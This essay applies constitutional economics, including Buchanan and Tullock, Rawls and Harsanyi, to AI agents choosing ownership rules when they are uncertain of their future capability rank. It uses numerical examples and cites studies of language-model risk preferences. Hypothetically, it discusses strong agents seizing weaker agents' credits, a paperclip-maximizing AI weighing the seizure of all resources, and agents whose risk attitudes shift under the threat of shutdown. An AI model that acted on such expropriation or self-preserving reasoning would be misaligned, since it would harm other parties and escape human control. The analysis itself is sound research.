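# Does uncertainty about relative capability lead AI agents to choose rules that protect the weakest?

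## What constitutional economics predicts about agents who do not know their future rank

Constitutional economics studies how people choose the rules they live under, rather than how they behave under existing rules. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock laid its foundations in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). One of the field's central claims is that self-interested people will agree on rules that favour nobody in particular if they cannot tell how the rules will affect them. Buchanan and Tullock were writing about humans, but the reasoning does not depend on the chooser being human.

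Suppose three AI agents, run by different companies, earn credits by working on a shared pool of machines. They differ in capability, meaning their power to produce, bargain, fight and coordinate. Their developers will upgrade each agent several times over the coming years, and nobody knows which upgrades will succeed. Before work starts, the agents have to settle who may own things, and in particular whether an agent that is able to seize another's credits may do so. An agent certain of ending up strongest would want seizure allowed, while one certain of ending up weakest would want it banned. But none of them knows its future rank in capability, and Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts that this uncertainty will change which rule each agent asks for.

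### Choosing rules and choosing within them

The three agents face a constitutional choice, meaning that they are choosing the rules under which they will make later decisions. *The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) distinguishes choosing rules, as when a poker group decides between stud and draw, from choosing within them, as when a player decides whether to fold. A single political act can do both. A legislature that bans burning brush changes the rules for landowners while acting within its own voting rules.

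They also point out that traffic rules do not require drivers to be equally skilled, and that one reason to prefer a particular set of rules is that it lets good and bad drivers share the road. An ownership rule for agents of different capability must likewise let more and less capable agents operate under it together.

Buchanan and Tullock's own problem was narrower than ownership. In chapter 6 of their book, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Call the size of the group N and the number who must agree n. The chooser weighs two costs:

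- C(n), the external cost, is what the chooser expects to lose from decisions that others take against its interests. It falls as n rises and reaches zero when n = N, because a chooser with a veto can block anything that harms it.
- D(n), the decision cost, is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with n, and steeply near unanimity, where every holdout can demand the whole gain from the deal.

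The rational chooser picks the n that minimizes C(n) + D(n). For most public business, that number is less than N. But confiscation of property can harm a person so much that C(n) stays high until nearly everyone must agree, so for decisions about property the chooser wants near-unanimity. By this reasoning, each of the three agents would want something like a veto over later changes in who owns what.

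If choosers knew which side of later disputes they would be on, they would do this calculation differently and would not agree. Buchanan and Tullock therefore assume that choosers cannot predict their roles in the many decisions that follow, and expect to win some and lose others. The choosers are still self-interested, but they have no reason to vote for rules that favour a class or group because they cannot tell which one they will belong to. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who discuss the rules before a game. No player knows which rule will help them in a particular round, so they all want rules that make a good game for the average player.

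They also work out what it would take for someone to support a partisan rule. The person would have to foresee which issues will arise, foresee how the general rule would settle some of them, expect to do badly on those, and know of another rule that would do better. Buchanan and Tullock concede that these conditions may often hold. But the gain must also exceed whatever the partisan rule costs the person on every other issue, which takes something near omniscience to know, and everybody else must agree to it. An agent that proposed "the strongest may take what it likes" would need good grounds for thinking it will be the strongest for as long as the rule stands, and it would need the others to sign. (The authors exempt groups in which one faction can count on staying dominant.)

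### General rules and lasting rules

How uncertain people are about what a choice will do to them depends partly on what they are choosing. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a dairy farmer who opposes a cut in milk price supports because it would almost surely cost him money. The same farmer might support a rule against political interference with any prices. He would lose his supports, but so would other producers, and he would find it much harder to work out whether he would gain or lose overall.

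A rule's duration has a similar effect. A balanced-budget rule that runs for decades, for example, will constrain budgets nobody can yet foresee. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that people become less sure of their own stake as rules become more general and more permanent, and that this makes agreement easier.

The argument from permanence is weaker than it looks, because a chooser that cares mostly about the near future can ignore the distant uncertainty and vote for whatever benefits it now. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule raises this objection in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), which examines these mechanisms in the US Constitution. If an agent values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, the first two years of a permanent rule carry 1 − δ² of its total weight, which is about 10 percent when δ is 0.95 and 51 percent when δ is 0.7. In the second case, an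 agent that knows it will be ahead for two years has a strong reason to vote as if it will be ahead permanently.

The US Constitutional Convention of 1787 provides some support for the objection. George Mason told the delegates that within a few years their descendants would be spread through the lowest classes of society, so even selfish men should provide for those classes. Yet Vermeule notes that delegates from small and large states often pursued their short-term interests anyway, and that they settled the major questions partly by frank bargaining.

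One remedy is to delay when a rule takes effect. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment postpones any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so legislators cannot vote themselves an immediate raise. Our three agents could likewise agree that their ownership rule starts only after the next round of upgrades, when today's ranks will be a poorer guide to their relative capability, but until then whichever agent is weakest has no protection.

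### The veil of uncertainty and the veil of ignorance

Buchanan and Tullock described a condition that economists call the veil of uncertainty, in which real agents know who they are but cannot predict how a lasting rule will affect them. It is easy to confuse with the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which imagined choosers do not know who they are.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on the economics website Econlib, distinguishes the two with what he calls Buchanan's standard example, liability rules for accidents. You may know a great deal about yourself, including how well you drive, and still not know whether you will cause an accident or suffer one. You can therefore agree with your neighbours on who should pay without pretending to be anybody else. Caplan adds that a king does not have to forget that he is king. Buchanan's test is whether the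 king, too, can reasonably expect to benefit from the rule.

Vermeule puts the contrast more formally, using two people, A and B, who will live under a rule. Behind Rawls's veil, the chooser knows what the rule will do to A and to B but not which of them she is. Under a real constitution, she usually knows that she is A but not whether A or B will gain more.

Anyone can imagine being behind the veil of ignorance, although Brennan and Buchanan note the doubt about whether real people can choose as if they did not know who they are. The veil of uncertainty depends on people's actual circumstances, so one can check whether it is present. Two drivers who have yet to collide are behind it, but a surgeon and a patient drafting malpractice rules are not, because both know which of them would be the defendant. An AI agent may know its own test scores and computing budget exactly and still be behind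 this veil, as long as it can predict little from them about its rank over the life of the rule.

### Three kinds of ownership rule

A rule can treat unequal agents in at least three ways. A capability-blind right fully protects every agent, whatever its capability. For example, no agent may take another's credits without consent. A threshold rule protects only agents above some level of capability, such as by securing the credits of only those agents that pass a certain test. A floor rule guarantees every agent a minimum and leaves the rest unprotected. For example, each agent keeps its first 100 credits, but a stronger agent may take anything beyond that.

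Suppose the strongest agent holds 1,000 credits, the middle one 400 and the weakest 150, and only the weakest fails the test. The rules then protect the following amounts from expropriation, which means taking an agent's holdings without consent or compensation.

| Agent | Holdings | Safe under a capability-blind right | Safe under a threshold rule | Safe under a floor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
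| Strongest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Middle | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Weakest | 150 | 150 | 0 | 100 |

A capability-blind right protects every agent's holdings equally but does not make those holdings equal. The strongest agent still owns nearly seven times as much as the weakest, and an agent that owns nothing gets only security for what it may earn later. A floor rule gives the weakest agent two thirds of what it would have under a capability-blind right, so it already removes much of the danger of ending up last. Fear of ruin might therefore explain why agents would choose a floor rule, but not why they would go further and choose a capability-blind right.

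The threshold rule can be general in the ordinary sense of the word. "Every agent that passes the test keeps its holdings" singles out no particular agent, applies to all future cases and could stay in force for a century. Buchanan later defended a stricter standard with the economist Roger Congleton. Their generality norm, as Liberty Fund (2013) summarises it, excludes from the vote every policy that benefits one party or small group at the expense of others. This rules out a threshold rule that lets the strong take from the weak, but permits a capability-blind right. Self-interested agents still need a reason to adopt the norm, and under the theory that reason has to come from the risk that they themselves will fall below the threshold.

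### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI agents, the argument rests on five premises, and evidence could count against each of them.

1. *Each agent chooses the rule that best serves its own aims.* The aims need not be selfish, since Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning covers whatever a chooser wants more of. Agents that voted the same way whether or not they knew their future rank would count against this premise. If an agent that knows it will always be strongest still backs a capability-blind right, at a cost to its own aims, then something other than self-interest under uncertainty explains the vote.

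2. *No agent can predict its rank over the life of the rule.* Accurate forecasts would count against this, and so would a record in which the early leaders were still leading many upgrades later. King, in *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, describes what follows in human politics: people who can foresee that a new rule will hurt them withhold their consent unless somebody compensates them.

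3. *The rule lasts, and the agents care about its later years.* Repeal soon after the ranks become clear would count against this. So would rules too narrow to bind anyone later. Vermeule's example is *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the US presidential election of 2000. The Supreme Court limited its reasoning to the facts before it, and the majority thereby avoided the question of how that reasoning might work against them in future cases.

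4. *The weakest are parties to the choice, and their consent counts.* Buchanan and Tullock simply assume unanimity at this stage, because any other voting rule would itself need a rule for choosing it, and so on without end. Strong agents that wrote the ownership rule among themselves and then imposed it on the rest would show the premise to be false.

5. *The parties will keep the rule.* Brennan and Buchanan warn that agreed rules tempt people to break them. Ownership resembles the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does best by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, although both do worse if both break it. Traffic rules are easier to sustain, because a driver seldom gains from using the wrong side of the road. The evidence against this premise would be an agent that seized what it could once it was strong enough, and came out ahead.

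If all five hold, no agent will push for a rule that favors a particular rank, because it cannot count on having that rank. The agents may still disagree about how rules work, which Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, distinguish from what a chooser wants. For example, one agent might oppose secure ownership because it expects credits to pile up unused, and discussion could change its mind. The theory allows for that kind of disagreement, but a split that follows the agents' expected ranks would count against it.

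Caplan (Econlib, 2010) offers a rival prediction, arguing that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. He proposed testing the two theories against the text of Magna Carta, a few paragraphs at a time. Researchers could run the same test on AI agents by comparing the rule the agents adopt with their ranks on the day they adopt it. If the agents choose a threshold just below those who were strong that day, Caplan has the better explanation.

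The five premises also don't imply any one of the three ownership rules. Buchanan and Tullock's chooser, whose position varies more or less at random, wants the rule with the best average outcome across positions. That could be a threshold rule if the agents above the line gained more than those below it lost. Brennan and Buchanan describe a more cautious chooser, who concentrates on avoiding disaster. They imagine a rule under which a lottery picks one citizen to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of becoming the dictator, but they think almost everyone would still refuse, because the possible losses far outweigh the expected gains. Even a chooser who averages would therefore refuse if the worst outcome were bad enough. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagree over much the same point, with Rawls focusing on the worst position and Harsanyi on the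 average. For the three agents, the choice of ownership rule depends on how bad it would be to end up without protection and how likely each of them thinks that is.

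## How uncertainty about rank changes the choice between rules

A small example puts numbers on how bad it would be to end up without protection, and how likely. Ten agents each earn 10 credits per period. Before their next upgrades they must choose one of three rules:

- The capability-blind rule protects everyone, so each agent keeps its 10.
- The threshold rule protects only the eight strongest, who take everything from the two weakest and share it equally.
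- The floor rule also lets the eight strongest take from the two weakest, but they must leave each of them 4.

The upgrades shuffle the ranks at random, so every agent has a 0.2 chance of landing in the bottom two. Suppose the new ranks last as long as the rule does, so that we only need to do the arithmetic for one period.

### When taking wastes credits and when it adds to them

In case 1, seizure is wasteful because agents spend effort on attack and defence, and a quarter of whatever the strong take is lost. Under the threshold rule, the eight strong agents take 20 credits, of which 15 survive, so each gains 1.875 and has an income of 11.875. An agent choosing before the upgrades expects 0.8 × 11.875 + 0.2 × 0 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 it would keep under the blind rule. So even a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its expected income, chooses the blind rule.

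In case 2, the strong use credits more productively than the weak could, so each credit they take becomes worth 1.5. The 20 credits they take become 30, each strong agent ends up with 13.75, and expected income under the threshold rule is 11. The risk-neutral agent now chooses the threshold rule.

The agent's uncertainty is the same in both cases. When every agent has the same odds of holding each rank, its expected income is the group's total income divided by ten. A risk-neutral agent therefore supports taking whenever the credits are worth more to the taker than to the loser. Not knowing its rank makes it impartial between positions, but it is still willing to leave the bottom two agents with nothing.

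A risk-averse agent gives more weight to the bottom positions. If its utility is the square root of its income, for example, its first 4 credits give it 2 units of utility and the next 5 add only 1. The table shows the results for both kinds of agent.

| Case and rule | Strong agent's income | Weak agent's income | Expected income | Expected square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, blind | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.162 |
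| Case 1, floor | 11.125 | 4 | 9.7 | 3.068 |
| Case 1, threshold | 11.875 | 0 | 9.5 | 2.757 |
| Case 2, blind | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.162 |
| Case 2, floor | 12.25 | 4 | 10.6 | 3.200 |
| Case 2, threshold | 13.75 | 0 | 11 | 2.966 |

In case 2 the square-root agent ranks the floor rule first, the blind rule second and the threshold rule last. The risk of ending up with nothing is enough to make it reject the threshold rule, but once it is guaranteed 4 credits, it would rather gamble with the other 6 than protect them.

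### The break-even probability

The odds need not be the same for everyone. Let p be one agent's own chance of landing in the bottom two, s a strong agent's income under the threshold rule, and u its utility. The agent is indifferent between the threshold rule and the blind rule when

(1 − p) · u(s) + p · u(0) = u(10).

If u(0) = 0, solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = 1 − u(10) / u(s).

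An agent prefers the blind rule if its chance of ending up unprotected is above p*, and the threshold rule if that chance is below p*.

| | Risk-neutral agent | Square-root agent |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.158 | 0.082 |
| Case 2 | 0.273 | 0.147 |

At a chance of 0.2, only the risk-neutral agent in case 2 falls below its break-even point. But the margins are not wide. A risk-neutral agent in case 1 that estimates its chance at 0.1 expects 10.69 under the threshold rule, so it would vote for a rule that makes the group as a whole poorer.

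The floor rule has its own break-even point against the blind rule. For a risk-neutral agent, it is the same as before, because smaller takings reduce the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion. For the square-root agent in case 2, it is 0.225, so between 0.147 and 0.225 this agent rejects the threshold rule but still doesn't want full protection.

### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's worst case

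Harsanyi built a moral theory on this kind of calculation. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace it to what economists now call the Impartial Observer Theorem, which took up a few lines in a 1953 paper. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, restates the idea that you make a moral judgement about two social systems when you choose between them as if you had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of their n members. If you also maximize expected utility, you will always choose the system with the higher average utility.

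For example, under the floor rule in case 2, eight of the ten agents have a utility of 3.5 and two have a utility of 2, so the average is 3.2. That is also the expected utility of an agent that does not yet know which of the ten positions it will have. By Harsanyi's standard, the floor rule is best if all ten have square-root utility, and the threshold rule is best if all ten are risk-neutral.

For Harsanyi, a person making a moral choice must set aside what he knows about his own position. A wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is expressing only a personal preference. The chooser must also imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi thinks this is possible because the same basic psychological laws govern all human preferences, but nobody could safely assume that about agents built by different companies.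 The ten agents don't need either step, because they actually don't know their future rank and each keeps its own goals whatever its rank. Each agent therefore needs only one utility function.

Rawls's choosers use the maximin principle, ranking each rule by its worst outcome. The worst outcomes here are 10, 4 and 0, so maximin selects the blind rule in both cases and for every kind of agent, which no other method considered so far does.

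According to Harsanyi, Rawls favored maximin because he objected to using probabilities that no empirical evidence supports and thought a maximin choice would be easier to justify to others, including one's own descendants. Gray's lecture slides, *Harsanyi and Rawls*, add three more of Rawls's reasons: the decision is important enough to call for caution, a rational person need not be bent on wealth or power, and the method needs little information about utility. The last reason has some appeal for AI agents, which can rank 10, 4 and 0 without knowing anything about one another's goals. Harsanyi concedes that needing so little information makes maximin a handy approximation in problems such as setting income tax rates.

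But he thinks maximin is absurd as a basic principle. If you had to choose between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that you could only reach by plane, maximin would require you to stay in New York because the plane might crash, however safe the flight and however good the job. Similarly, if the strong agents could make each credit worth a thousand times as much, eight of the ten agents would end up with 2,510 credits each, but maximin would still select the rule that gives everyone 10.

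Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if she loses. Your choice shows which outcome you consider at least as likely as the other. We can use break-even probabilities to interpret the choice of a rule in the same way. A risk-neutral agent that chooses the blind rule over the threshold rule in case 2 acts as if its chance of landing in the bottom two were at least 0.273. According to Harsanyi, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, and he sees no rational basis for this. Every descendant except the worst-off could also complain that their ancestor had given the worst-off undue priority.

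Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was meant for large-scale institutions, not for a doctor deciding how to treat patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that he could restate his examples for hundreds of thousands of patients without changing anything. A rule about ownership is a large-scale institution in any case, so this part of the disagreement has little bearing on the ten agents.

When Harsanyi argues that a single dose of antibiotic should go to the patient it would help most, he stresses that neither patient already owns it. The threshold rule takes credits that the weak have already earned, so someone who agrees with him about the antibiotic could still consider the rule unjust. But that is a moral objection, and an agent that only wants to further its own aims would need some other reason to treat the worst outcome as certain.

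Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about ideals rather than a technical point of decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. If Moehler is right, Rawls's case for maximin does not automatically carry over to self-interested agents, who may not share his ideals. Rawls's objection to unsupported probabilities carries over better. It doesn't apply in the example, where everyone knows the odds, but agents facing their first round of upgrades would have no track record from which to estimate them. Even then, they would find it much easier to judge whether their chance was likely to be above or below the break-even point than to estimate the chance itself.

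*Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a critique of Rawls on Econlib, questions maximin because it depends on psychological assumptions that may not hold for rational people in general. Which rule AI agents choose also depends a good deal on how they actually treat risk.

### Whether AI agents would want insurance

An agent that values each extra unit of resources equally has no reason to insure against a bad outcome. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI that wants to make paperclips and gets the same number from every dollar. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing all the resources in the universe, it will turn down any certain payment of less than half of them. Among the ten agents in case 2, this AI would choose the threshold rule.

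Harsanyi points out that utility functions of this kind record how much someone wants various things, so such an agent's choice isn't a sign of bravery. A person who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 wants the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Whether an AI agent would give up resources for protection therefore depends on how much more of its goal it can achieve with extra resources. An agent with one finite task may have little use for resources beyond what the task requires, while an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more.

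Forethought, a research organization, proposes that developers train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last. Its preferred utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the agent's wealth in dollars. In case 2, an agent with this function ranks the rules differently depending on what a credit is worth. If a credit is worth $1 and the agent owns nothing else, the sums are so small that it behaves almost like a risk-neutral agent and ranks the threshold rule first. If a credit is worth $1,000, the threshold rule gives it an expected utility of 0.8, while the other two rules both give it almost exactly 1, because $4,000 provides nearly all the utility it can get. It would then strongly oppose the threshold rule but hardly care whether it got a floor or a capability-blind right.

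Agents might reason their way out of risk aversion, for example by considering the average outcome across their copies. Suppose a square-root agent has a hundred copies, each in a separate group of ten, and cares about their average income. Bad luck in one group would offset good luck in another, so in case 2 the average under the threshold rule would almost certainly be close to 11. The agent's expected utility would be about 3.32, against 3.26 for the floor rule and 3.16 for the blind rule, so it would switch to the threshold rule. Forethought notes that this argument doesn't work for its own proposed function, because if an agent with that function dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole set. Spreading the risk also wouldn't help if all the copies run the same model and one failed upgrade drops all hundred into the bottom two at once, which could happen.

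Even a paperclip maximizer might want insurance if running out of resources meant being shut down. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* analyses agents that must stop permanently when their resources run out, and finds that this constraint can change their attitude to risk. Suppose that in case 2 an agent left with nothing loses a future worth V credits. A risk-neutral agent then expects 10 + V under the blind rule and 11 + 0.8V under the threshold rule, so it prefers the blind rule if V is more than 5, which is half a period's income. But if 4 credits are enough to keep it running, it expects 10.6 + V under the floor rule, which is more than it expects under the blind rule for any value of V.

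In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered AI models a choice between a sure amount, ranging from 5 to 15 tokens, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The gamble's expected value was 10 tokens, but OpenAI's full-size GPT-4.1 treated it as equal to about 7.6 tokens for sure. For GPT-5.6 the figure was 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens and the model switched between 9 and 10. The researchers suspect that newer models calculate the expected value and follow it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more cautious and responded more to the setting.

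Most of the models they tested also became more cautious as the stakes rose. The researchers raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, with each gamble paying either half or one and a half times its expected value. They measured how much expected value each model would give up for certainty. In case 2, an agent that chooses the blind rule over the threshold rule gives up 1 credit in 11, or about 9 percent.

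| Model | Given up for certainty at $10 | Given up for certainty at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

Taken at face value, these figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol would choose the threshold rule at both ends of the scale, Claude Sonnet 5 would choose the blind rule at both ends, and the other two models would switch as the stakes rose. These predictions are rough. Relative to their average, the gambles vary as much as income does under the threshold rule, but only the threshold rule can leave the model with nothing, so a cautious model might well find it worse than the gambles.

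Whom the agent is choosing for can also matter. Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.1 when playing for its own tokens, 8.0 when playing for a human, and 9.5 when playing for another AI. GPT-5.6 gave the same answer in all three cases. An agent that votes on ownership rules for a human client might therefore ask for more protection than it would want for itself.

Models sometimes choose the safer option for reasons unrelated to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between a fixed share of decisions they could make without human review and a gamble with a much higher average share. In one case, Opus 5 took the lower, fixed share, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its mistakes. A model that reasoned this way about ownership might protect the weak without considering its own odds of becoming one of them, so its vote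 would not be evidence for Buchanan and Tullock's theory.

Choices between lotteries also do not reliably predict behaviour elsewhere. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and 547 people. A model's answers to survey questions about risk predicted how risky its responses to real personal dilemmas would be, but its lottery choices did not. Choosing a rule to live under is another kind of decision, which researchers have tested separately in the laboratory.

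Developers can change a model's attitude to risk, but only partly. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious at low stakes and then gave it gambles with astronomically high ones. It chose the safe option 2 percent of the time before training and about 70 percent of the time after training with the most successful methods. Choosing a lasting rule about who may own things is a high-stakes decision, so an agent that is cautious in small gambles might not be cautious when it votes on such a rule.

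### Expecting to rise

The ten agents all face the same odds, but once the odds differ a little, uncertainty can work against the weak. In *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, Bénabou and Ok (2001) examine the old explanation that poorer voters do not tax the rich more heavily because they hope to be rich themselves one day. They prove that voters can hold such hopes without misjudging their chances, even though a majority cannot end up above average.

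The argument requires that people's expected future income rise with their current income, but by less for each extra dollar. In one example, people earn $16,000, $36,000 or $91,000. The middle group is 44 percent of the population and earns less than the mean of about $42,000. Its children have a 38.5 percent chance of falling to the bottom, a 30 percent chance of staying in the middle and a 31.5 percent chance of reaching the top, which gives them an expected income of $45,625. So 77 percent of people are below the mean at any time, yet 67 percent expect their children to be above it. If they are risk-neutral, that majority will vote against redistributing the next generation's income.

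Something similar can happen among the ten agents. Suppose the agent now ranked last has a 0.74 chance of being in the bottom two after the upgrades, and each of the other nine has a 0.14 chance, so the probabilities still add up to two places. In case 1 the risk-neutral break-even probability is 0.158, so the nine agents with a 0.14 chance prefer the threshold rule, even though it cuts the group's total income from 100 to 95. One of these nine is in the bottom two today, but it votes to remove protection for the weakest because it expects to rank higher after the upgrades.

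In the constitutional argument, Buchanan and Tullock count on mobility between groups to keep coalitions from becoming permanent, and so to make fair rules possible. But Bénabou and Ok find that mobility can also persuade people near the bottom to side with those at the top. In their basic model, the longer a policy lasts, the less support there is for redistribution. Brennan and Buchanan expected longer-lasting rules to make it easier to agree on impartial terms, but such rules also give people who hope to rise more time to do so.

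The effect disappears when everyone has the same expected income, as in the original ten-agent example. It also depends on majority voting. Under the unanimity that Buchanan and Tullock assume, the agent in last place would refuse. Risk aversion weakens the effect too. Using American income data, Bénabou and Ok calculate that 64 percent of people were below the mean in both 1969 and 1979, while 51 percent could reasonably expect to be above it two decades later. That would be enough to defeat redistribution if voters were risk-neutral. But if people's utility is the square root of their income, the mobility data for 1969 to 1976 put support for redistribution at between 69 and 81 percent over 21 years. Bénabou and Ok conclude that in the United States the desire for insurance probably outweighs the hope of rising. AI agents that simply maximize expected value would have no desire for insurance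 to offset that hope.

### How high a floor the agents would choose

The floor of 4 credits was arbitrary, and a capability-blind right is a floor of 10. Suppose the agents can set the floor at any level, again with equal odds. In case 2, lowering it by one credit gives each strong agent 0.375 credits. An agent has a 0.8 chance of gaining 0.375 credits and a 0.2 chance of losing 1, so its expected gain of 0.3 credits exceeds its expected loss of 0.2.

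When the floor is close to 10, strong and weak agents have nearly the same income, so a credit matters about equally to both. Any agent with a smooth utility curve, however cautious, will therefore want to lower the floor at least slightly. The square-root agent would set it at 5.24. An agent with logarithmic utility, which is more risk-averse, would set it at 7.33, and one with twenty times the square-root agent's relative risk aversion would set it at about 9.7. To choose the full 10, an agent would have to follow maximin or have a sharp kink in its preferences there. An agent has such a kink if it dislikes losing an earned credit more than 1.5 times as much as it likes gaining one.

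In case 1, by contrast, lowering the floor by one credit gives an agent a 0.8 chance of gaining only 0.1875 credits. That is an expected gain of 0.15, against the same expected loss of 0.2, so every risk-neutral or risk-averse agent wants the floor at 10. They choose a capability-blind right because taking is wasteful and they all face the same odds.

Trade could bring case 2 closer to case 1. If the strong can turn 10 credits into 15, they could borrow from the weak and repay them with interest, so nobody would have to seize anything. If trade were costless and the gains were split equally, all ten agents would have 11 credits under the blind rule. A square-root agent would prefer that to any floor rule, even if trading costs took 70 percent of the gain. A risk-neutral agent would go back to the threshold rule as soon as trade cost more than seizure.

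All the agents in these examples are uncertain about their rank, yet between them they choose all three rules. Uncertainty leads agents to choose capability-blind rights only when it comes with something else, such as wasteful seizure or easy trade combined with a dislike of risk.

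## What people and AI agents choose when they do not know their position

How much protection agents want for the weakest depends on how much they dislike risk. We can't calculate this for real people or AI systems, so researchers have asked both to choose rules before learning how those rules will affect them. Most of the experiments deal with incomes, votes or help from a machine. Few let one party seize what another owns, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about ownership.

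### Students choosing how to distribute income

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe one of the most frequently cited experiments in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They asked groups of five university students to agree on one of four principles:

- *Highest floor*: make the income of the worst-off person as high as possible.
- *Highest average*: make average income as high as possible.
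- *Average with a floor*: make average income as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- *Average with a limited gap*: make average income as high as possible while limiting the difference between the richest and the poorest.

The table shows how the principles differ. It uses Frohlich and Oppenheimer's five income classes, but the incomes are invented.

| Income class | Distribution A | Distribution B | Distribution C |
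|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 5% | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Next 10% | $30,000 | $24,000 | $19,000 |
| Middle 50% | $24,000 | $21,000 | $18,000 |
| Next 25% | $14,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Poorest 10% | $6,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Average | $21,100 | $19,600 | $17,300 |

A group that chooses the highest average gets A, and one that chooses the highest floor gets C. A group that chooses the highest average with a floor of $10,000 gets B. If it sets the floor at $14,000 instead, it gets C, the same result as choosing the highest floor.

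The students first worked alone. They ranked the principles, studied some example distributions, took a comprehension test and ranked the principles again. In each of four practice rounds, they picked a principle, drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. They also saw what the other principles would have paid them.

Then each group of five discussed the principles for at least five minutes. The stakes were now higher, and the students did not know which distributions they would face. They had to agree on a principle unanimously in a secret ballot. If they failed to agree, a random draw determined their pay.

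*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of 34 groups chose the average with a floor, two chose the average with a limited gap, one chose the highest average and one chose the highest floor. The other seven could not agree.

Rawls's choosers would have picked the highest floor, which only one group did. The most popular choice is closer to what the square-root agent did in case 2 of the ten-agent example, where it accepted some risk once it had a guaranteed minimum. But the counts show only which principle each group chose, so a group that insisted on a very high floor counts the same as one that settled for a token minimum.

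The students also had no income before the draw, so none of them had any to lose to another. Most groups were willing to give up some average income to avoid the worst outcomes, which is the reasoning behind a floor rule. They could not vote on a capability-blind right.

### Choosing how many votes a decision needs

Buchanan and Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (2020), Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues put a version of that question to 130 people in Nuremberg. Each participant considered 21 proposals, each of which would give every member of a five-person group a randomly drawn gain or loss.

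Participants knew the possible amounts and their probabilities but not their own draw. They chose how many yes votes, from one to five, each proposal would need to pass. For three of the proposals, they later learned their draw and voted under the requirement that one randomly selected member had chosen, so any member's choice could be the one that counted.

In one proposal, each person had a two-thirds chance of gaining €1.50 and a one-third chance of losing €4. If three people gain and two lose, the group loses €3.50 in total, so a simple majority would pass a harmful proposal. If four gain and one loses, the group gains €2. If everyone votes in their own interest, requiring four votes is therefore best, with an expected gain of €0.33 per person. A simple majority gives €0.10, and unanimity gives €0.20 because it blocks some proposals that would benefit the group.

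In general, let E− be the average loss among people who lose and E+ the average gain among people who gain. The best number of votes for a group of n people is

n × E− / (E− + E+), rounded up.

Participants chose the best number of votes 34 percent of the time. They protected the minority too little in 23 percent of choices, protected it too much in 27 percent, and protected the wrong side in 16 percent. On average they asked for more votes when losses were large, but only by 0.43 votes for each one-vote rise in the best number. Their choices would have secured about 63 percent of the available gains.

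They also asked for more votes when losses became more likely, although the likelihood does not affect the best number. Grüner and colleagues found only weak evidence of the general caution expected from risk-averse people. So these people were willing to protect minorities when they did not know their own stake, but many misjudged how much protection to give. An AI agent could do the arithmetic exactly, so human errors may be a poor guide to its choices.

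Other experiments studied people who already know more about their stake. Hoffmann and Renes found strong signs that people's preferences among group decision rules respond to their own expected payoffs, and that this can stop a group from adopting an efficient rule. But in an experiment that Grüner and colleagues discuss, Engelmann and Grüner found that concern for efficiency could lead people who knew their stakes to choose rules that did not favour them.

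### Saving more people or helping the worst off

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, gave people dilemmas in which the greater good conflicted with another moral concern. One was whether a driverless car should endanger its passenger to spare a larger number of pedestrians. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. They were then more likely to favour the greater good when they judged the ordinary version of the dilemma.

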